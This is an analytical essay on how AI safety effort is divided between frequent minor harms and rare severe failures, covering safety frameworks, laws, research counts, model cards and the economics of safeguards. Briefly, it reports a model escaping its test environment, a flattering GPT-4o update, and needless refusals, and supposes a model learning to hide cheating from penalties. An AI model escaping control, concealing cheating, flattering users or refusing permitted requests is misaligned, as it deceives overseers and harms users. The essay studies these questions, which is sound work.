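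Imagine 1,000 AI systems, ten of which will fail severely within a year. The table compares two possible warning signs.

| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the sign, among the 10 that fail severely | 8 | 8 |
| Systems with the sign, among the other 990 | 99 | 792 |
| Chance of a severe failure with the sign | 7.5% | 1% |
| Chance of a severe failure without it | 0.2% | 1% |

Each sign appears in eight of the ten severe failures, so an investigator who studied only those failures could not tell which sign is the better warning. Sign B is useless as a warning because it is just as common in the other systems. Sign A is valuable because a system that shows it is over 30 times as likely to fail severely as one that does not, even though more than nine in ten systems that show it do not fail severely.

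To identify signs like A, researchers would have to choose candidates in advance, record how often each appears in many AI systems, and then see which systems fail severely. They would also have to adjust for how much each system is used, as Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked. Severe failures may be too rare for this to work soon, so researchers might have to use serious near misses instead, such as an agent gaining control of a system it had no permission to enter.

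Even if a minor failure predicts severe ones, fixing it may not prevent them. In mining, for example, rockfalls might predict deaths only because both happen more often underground. To show that fixing a minor failure does prevent severe ones, researchers would need to remove it from some systems and see whether severe failures become rarer there than in the others.

AI developers can do this more easily than refinery managers, because they can train two copies of the same model. They could reward cheating on simple tasks in one copy and penalise it in the other, then test both in simulated situations where serious damage is possible. If the copy that had learned not to cheat also did less damage, that would be good evidence that cheating and serious damage have a common cause, at least in the simulation.

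The experiment could mislead researchers if the penalties taught the model to hide its cheating. Its record of minor failures would then improve even though it cheated as often as before, much as fear of punishment kept some incidents out of the records at Texas City. The researchers would therefore need tests for cheating that they had not used in training.

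## Whether safety effort neglects frequent, minor harm

Where minor and severe failures have different causes, fixing one kind does little to prevent the other, so companies, researchers and governments have to decide how much work to put into each. Judging whether they neglect minor harm requires knowing how they divide that work now. AI companies do not usually publish what they spend on preventing harms of different severity, so the evidence comes from safety policies, laws and research papers, which all leave a lot out.

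### How bad a harm has to be to count

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. They define severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity, and write that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Their example is a self-driving car crash, which doesn't qualify because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen regularly.

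Shah and colleagues focus on severe harm because they are deciding which harms need unusual precautions, and they write that other risks matter too. For most risks they recommend "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and fixes what goes wrong. They reject this approach for severe harm because waiting for such harm to happen would be unacceptable.

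The usual approach of observing harms and then mitigating them works only if somebody notices the harm. It suits robotaxi collisions, which sensors record, but it misses false beliefs that leave users satisfied and loneliness that grows over months. These harms are also too mild to justify special precautions.

Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, in which an AI system does harm without "knowing" that it will, because they expect normal engineering practice to make severe mistakes very unlikely. Most wrong search summaries are probably mistakes in this sense.

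OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A harm that is already common would presumably not count as novel. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, has a lower threshold and includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion.

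That lower threshold resembles the one in SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law is about single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot whose wrong advice about doses killed one person a week would kill 52 people in a year, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

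SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it might not cover a case like the strike on the school in Minab, which killed three times as many people as the threshold requires.

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A biased hiring system could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. An error that only wastes ten minutes of someone's time would not count.

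| Policy or law | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Significant harm to humanity |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
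| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death or serious injury, or a breach of fundamental rights law |

(New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.)

Except for the EU's, these thresholds exclude serious harms as well as minor ones, including single deaths, disabling injuries and false accusations that ruin a family. Together, these serious harms may do more damage than either trivial errors or disasters.

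California's law also excludes many near misses. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they see an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). But legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the reports go to a state office and may never become public.

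### What the thresholds reveal about effort

A company can write a policy about disasters and still put little work into preventing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for unknown risks.

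The companies may do more or less than they promise, but the low scores make it hard to argue that they have dealt with severe harm thoroughly enough that they should now turn to minor harm.

A company may still address a risk that its policy leaves out. OpenAI writes in the *Preparedness Framework* that its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI removed manipulation from the framework in April 2025, it planned to address it through monitoring, its terms of service and limits on political campaigning.

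More recent evidence suggests that severe risks can attract a lot of resources after a scare. In August 2026, after a model escaped from its test environment, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, and its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). There is no similar figure for what OpenAI spends on correcting ordinary errors, so it is unclear which problem gets more resources.

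### What researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. The companies' safety research increasingly dealt with training and testing models before release. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers covered deployment areas that Strauss and colleagues call high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors.

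Those percentages overstate the neglect because they are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also give the share of papers in each area that count as safety research. Based on these figures, the areas together make up roughly a sixth of the safety papers.

The count also relies on keywords in titles and abstracts. A paper about "hallucinations" counts as research on accuracy, but one about "truthfulness" may not. A paper on using AI to predict share prices could count under finance even if it doesn't discuss harm.

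Whether safety work happens before or after release doesn't show whether it addresses minor failures or disasters. Training a model to admit uncertainty happens before release and could prevent millions of small errors, while monitoring after release could catch someone planning a biological attack. Strauss and colleagues provide good evidence that researchers publish little about what happens to people who use AI, but much weaker evidence that researchers neglect minor failures.

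*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers mostly concern injustice and harms that people already experience, such as biased decisions with no way to appeal. The safety papers mostly concern what models can do and how they might go wrong, including when they are attacked or face unfamiliar situations.

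The ethics and safety groups are nearly equal in size because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the papers. They took every paper from two ethics conferences, and extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The similar sizes are therefore not evidence that the two fields receive equal effort.

The split between AI safety and AI ethics also does not match the split between severe and minor harm. Safety researchers study software bugs as well as catastrophes, while ethics researchers study false accusations and medical discrimination, which can destroy someone's life. Both fields also work on some of the same problems, such as explaining a model's decisions and preventing misuse.

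Even so, 95.4% of the papers hardly engage with the other field. An AI model scored the papers, and the researchers checked 272 of the scores. They agreed with the model only moderately at first, then revised some of their own judgements after reading its explanations. Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach outright, though this was about four times the rate among safety papers. Most researchers seem to be working on their own problems rather than arguing over priorities.

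### Which risks developers list

If developers thought mainly about disasters, the warnings they attach to their models would probably show it. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards, which are documents that describe AI models on the Hugging Face website. They compared the risks in these cards with a collection of risks from research papers and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

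| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content, malfunctions and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

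Developers who publish models on Hugging Face mostly listed ordinary problems such as biased or inaccurate output. Fewer than 1% of the risks they mentioned involved AI pursuing its own goals. This counts against the idea that fear of catastrophe dominates the whole field, although most of these developers do not work for the few companies that write policies about catastrophic risk.

Developers rarely mentioned malicious use, which accounts for over a fifth of the incidents. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot. It may be one, but the comparison exaggerates it if journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a wrong answer. Many models on the site may also be of little use to a fraudster.

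A bigger problem is that only about 2% of the cards described any risks. Most of the sections meant for risks still contained the blank template, and many developers copied their warnings from other cards. Listing a risk also takes almost no effort, so the lists show which risks developers think of but not which ones they work on.

### Work that few people call safety

Much of the work that reduces minor harm never appears in a safety policy or a research paper. Engineers correct wrong answers, moderators remove abusive images, and consumer protection officials pursue companies that mislead customers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely.

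Suppose a company employs 100 people to prevent disasters and 1,000 product engineers who spend a fifth of their time correcting common errors. The company puts twice as much effort into common errors as into disasters, but to an outsider who counts only the people with "safety" in their job titles, all the effort appears to go to disasters.

Effort to reduce severe harm is undercounted in the same way. Hospitals that prepare for epidemics and power companies that protect their networks from hackers reduce the damage an AI disaster could do, but they don't call this work AI safety.

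### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different risks.

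Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February 2024 experiment and 0.25 in the June one. It did not lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could be due to chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

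The only real hint that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms came in May, when those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In June, with more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and again could be due to chance.

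People were more convinced that AI could and would cause immediate harm than existential harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and similarly report that public concern rises when messages describe harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. Campaigners who want the public to care about AI may therefore have good reason to talk about present harm, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

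*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that the claim of distraction is false, but the experiments don't establish that. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on biological weapons cannot spend the same day on biased hiring software. The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they could not show whether years of warnings change what governments fund or which problems young researchers choose.

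A better test would track foundations' budgets. If foundations that began funding work on catastrophic risk then cut their grants for work on bias, while similar foundations did not, that would be evidence that the first kind of work distracts from the second. If they raised new money instead, both kinds of work could grow.

### What the next million dollars would do

Suppose minor failures cause $900 million of harm a year, 90% of the total, and severe failures cause an expected $100 million. If spending $1 million more on minor failures would cut their harm by 0.1%, it would save $0.9 million, less than the work costs. If spending it on severe failures would cut their expected harm by 2%, it would save $2 million. The extra $1 million should then go to severe failures, even though minor ones cause most of the harm.

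In this example, minor failures do nine times as much harm as severe ones. Work on minor failures is therefore the better choice if it cuts their harm by more than about 0.22%, a ninth of the percentage cut that work on severe failures would achieve.

The percentages could differ partly because of how much people already spend. The easiest fixes tend to come first, so another $1 million usually achieves less on a problem that already has a large budget. If increasing either budget by 1% cuts the remaining harm by 0.5%, the figures above fit budgets of $500 million for minor failures and $25 million for severe ones. In the next table, the harm stays the same and the budgets change.

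| Current budget for minor failures | Current budget for severe failures | Saved by $1 million more on minor failures | Saved by $1 million more on severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | $0.9 million | $2 million |
| $250 million | $250 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| $25 million | $500 million | $18 million | $0.1 million |

Under this assumption, a problem deserves more money if the harm it still does is large relative to current spending on it, so a large total is not enough by itself to justify spending more. For AI, neither the harm nor the spending is known well. Estimates of the harm from wrong search summaries alone range from millions of dollars to tens of billions, and published papers are a poor guide to spending.

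The assumption that spending reduces both kinds of harm equally well is also doubtful. An engineer who corrects a common error can see within days whether it has become rarer, but someone who tries to make a disaster 2% less likely may never know whether they succeeded. If the true reduction is 0.5%, the $1 million saves only $0.5 million. It would do more good if spent on minor failures, though neither option would save as much as it cost. But if the disaster's harm would be irreversible, preventing it has extra value that these sums leave out.

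Some safety work reduces both minor and severe harm. Suppose $1 million of better monitoring would cut minor harm by 0.08% and severe harm by 1.5%. It would reduce each kind slightly less than work aimed only at that kind, but it would save $2.22 million in total, more than either of the specialized options. Where minor and severe failures share causes, such work may be the best use of additional funding.

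Finding out where the harm occurs could also be valuable. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers protected access to records of how people use their products. If researchers found that a $50 million budget was going to the wrong problem, that access could easily repay its cost.

### Which faults companies fix anyway

Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy their customers. A programmer whose AI tool keeps writing broken code can switch to a competitor's. This may be why OpenAI advertises its reductions in factual errors. If companies would fix common faults anyway, outside funders can do more good by funding work on other problems.

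The papers that Strauss and colleagues counted fit this argument fairly well. The table shows how much of each group's research on generative AI dealt with each of four subjects.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medical settings | 0.6% | 1.5% |

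Companies devoted twice as large a share of their research as universities did to errors that customers can notice, but only a third as large a share to misinformation and phishing, which mainly hurt other people. The company figures are based on only 24 papers on errors and eight on misinformation, so a few more or fewer papers could change the pattern.

Commercial pressure does not correct faults that users like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people excessively. The update had looked good in early tests because users liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days after widespread complaints. The flattery was so extreme that many people found it ridiculous, but a model that flattered them a little less might have stayed in use. Users of Claude similarly gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

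Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice, such as a plausible but false answer about a medicine. And companies lose few customers when their products harm people who don't use them. The bakery owner in Ontario, for example, had not used Google's summary, so she could not punish Google by switching to another search engine.

Lawsuits can give companies a reason to care about people harmed by their products. Strauss and colleagues mention cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. But hardly anyone will sue over a loss of $50 unless thousands of people can sue together. Companies are therefore most likely to neglect minor harm to people who do not use their products, or harm that users do not notice.

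The legal incentive to prevent disasters is also too weak, in this case because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify.

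Companies also have the best evidence about harm from their products and a reason to keep it private. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records could expose a company to lawsuits by revealing bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. They suggest protecting companies that share such records, much as American law protects banks that report suspicious transactions. Without such protection, a company that looks hard for minor harm may end up worse off than one that doesn't.

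### Safeguards for everyone or for people at high risk

Safeguards can change a model for everyone or protect only the people and uses at greatest risk. Rose made a similar distinction in medicine between population and high-risk strategies. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, the change reached every user, including those who would never have reported a problem. Other safeguards are targeted. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers from October 2026, and Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the most dangerous capabilities to approved users.

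Ibrahim and colleagues measured a small drop in social satisfaction. A drop that size would hardly justify screening people for vulnerability, but it could justify removing flattery from the model for everyone, since users would lose little by it.

Other safeguards cause more harm as they affect more people. A stricter model may refuse to answer a nurse's question about an overdose because it resembles a question from someone in danger. Most needless refusals waste only a little time, but a few could leave a patient without urgent help.

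A hypothetical chatbot has a billion conversations a month, and a million of them involve someone in danger. Without new safeguards, 100 of that million end in severe harm, each costing $1 million. A stricter version would prevent half of these severe harms but refuse one in 100 harmless requests.

The company could use the stricter version for everyone or only in conversations that a detector flags. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the people in danger and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations. Using the stricter version only in flagged conversations would then prevent 40 severe cases instead of 50, but cause about 50,000 needless refusals instead of 10 million.

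| Average cost of a needless refusal | Net benefit if everyone gets the stricter version | Net benefit if only flagged conversations do |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $49 million | $40 million |
| $1 | $40 million | $40 million |
| $5 | About $0 | $39.8 million |

In this case, the choice between protecting everyone and protecting only those at high risk depends on whether a needless refusal costs more than about $1. Safety teams that count only the disasters they prevent would always choose the stricter version for everyone. To know whether that does more good than harm, they also need to measure needless refusals, which are a very common, minor failure.

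The detector has drawbacks too. It has to examine private conversations, and it will miss people who give no sign of being in danger. It may also work worse for people who write in less common languages, which would leave them less protected than others.

Applying an expensive safeguard only to dangerous uses can save a lot of money. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would pay $2 billion to monitor everything. If only a twentieth of that computing runs agents that can spend money or change important files, monitoring just those agents would cost $100 million. But the company would have to know in advance which uses are dangerous, and it would miss a chatbot that slowly isolates its users.

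Public health officials have decades of experience with such choices but have had little influence on AI policy. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, in *AI Governance*, cite a review of 638 sets of voluntary AI rules and guidelines. The reviewers identified 78 themes, none of which focused on public health.
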